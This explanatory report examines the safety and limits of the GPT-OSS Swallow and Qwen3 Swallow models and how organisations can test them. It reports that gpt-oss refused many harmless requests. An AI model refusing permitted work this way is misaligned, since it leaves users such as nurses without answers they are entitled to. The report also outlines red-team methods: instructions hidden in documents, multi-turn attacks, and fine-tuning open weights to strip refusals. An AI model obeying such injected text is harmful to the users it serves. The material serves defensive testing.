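Swallow LLM lists several uses it did not train or test GPT-OSS Swallow for. The most important for businesses is tool use, where a model calls other software, for example to search a database or book an appointment. Google Cloud's *OpenAI gpt-oss 120B* recommends the original model for tool use. The Swallow models may have kept some of this ability, but none of their three training stages was designed to preserve it. Swallow LLM tells users who need tool use to do their own post-training.

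The model may also give inconsistent answers about which model it is, because the team did not train it on the setting that controls this. A public office that has to tell citizens which system it uses should therefore display that information rather than rely on the model to provide it.

The team also used only medium reasoning effort and sequences of at most 32,768 tokens, so a 20,000-token contract leaves fewer than 12,800 tokens for the reasoning trace and the answer. The software can accept longer inputs, so a user may exceed the limit without seeing an error, and the quality of the answer is then unknown.

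### Why gpt-oss's refusals may not carry over

Swallow LLM also warns that the models "have not been tuned to ensure outputs align with human intent and safety considerations." The original gpt-oss had such training. In tests reported in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), none of the harmful requests in Japanese succeeded against gpt-oss-20b. In every language tested, it also refused many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so its low failure rate came partly from refusing too much.

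A model learns to refuse harmful requests in post-training, and catastrophic forgetting can erode this behavior like any other. Even harmless new data can make the model more willing to answer such requests, and if the data contains few of them, nothing in the training corrects this change.

Both GPT-OSS Swallow models and Qwen3 Swallow 32B started from models that were already post-trained, so further training could have weakened their existing refusals. Qwen3 Swallow 8B and 30B-A3B never received Alibaba's safety training.

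All five models may have learned from their teacher, gpt-oss-120b, to refuse some unsafe requests. The chat prompts came from real conversations, which include unsafe requests, and the teacher probably refused many of those requests. Unless the team removed the refusals, the Swallow models learned from them. CAT-Thinking's traces contain requests for permission, which suggests that cautious behavior can pass from one model to another, but a model that asks for permission will not necessarily refuse. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct mathematics, so it did not reinforce refusals.

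*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 other models with harmful medical requests in Japanese. Models specialised in medicine were less safe than general models of similar size, and safety declined as conversations went on. The researchers suggest that specialised fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards. But they mostly compared models from different developers, so other differences could explain part of the gap.

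Sakura Internet reports that the NEDO project's further-trained models stayed about as safe as their starting models, and that safety depended heavily on the choice of starting model. The release shows charts for selected models, but its text gives no safety result for Swallow. The two sources suggest that further training can preserve safety but doesn't do so reliably, so safety tests of gpt-oss can't replace tests of GPT-OSS Swallow.

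ABCI's summary of Okazaki's work in fiscal 2025 mentions research on making language models safer, but lists it separately from the released models. People outside the project have tested Qwen3 Swallow 8B on social norms and cultural bias, and it did well. Those tests measure judgement, so they don't show whether the model would refuse to explain how to do something it recognises as wrong.

### What a deploying organisation has to test

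An organisation planning to use a Swallow model should test the exact version it will run, with its own prompts and settings. Compressing the model, fine-tuning it or changing the prompt can alter its behaviour, so the organisation should repeat the tests after any of these changes. The tests should cover single requests and multi-turn conversations, in both Japanese and English. They should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, because a model that refuses these is of little use in a hospital.

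If the model reads outside documents, testers should hide instructions in some of them and check whether the model follows those instructions. They should examine the reasoning traces as well as the answers, since a trace may contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. They should also test ordinary reliability, including how often the model repeats itself, invents a rule or fails to finish.

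The NEDO project passed a model only if none of the attacks on it succeeded, so a pass is stronger evidence of safety when more attacks were tried. If 1% of attacks succeed against a model, it still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing 100 independent attempts, but almost no chance of passing 1,000. If none of n attempts succeeds, the true success rate of similar attacks is probably below 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts. This estimate does not cover kinds of attack that the testers did not try.

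Some of the necessary tools are public. The University of Tokyo's *東京大学 松尾・岩澤研究室、医療業務支援向け日本語 LLMおよび安全性検証ツール群を公開* announces the release of the project's software for attacking medical models and recording the results. A second program detects names and contact details in prompts so a hospital can mask them before they reach the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI, 2026) has published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI in healthcare.

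Outsiders can run these tests without the developers' permission because the weights are open. They can give the same harmful requests to gpt-oss-20b and to the fine-tuned and finished versions of GPT-OSS Swallow 20B to see where refusals change. With Qwen3 Swallow, they could also measure the effect of continual pre-training separately.

Because the weights are open, users can fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests, and the developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Outsiders also can't judge from the weights alone whether a particular hospital's or bank's system is safe, because that also depends on its prompts, filters and access rules.
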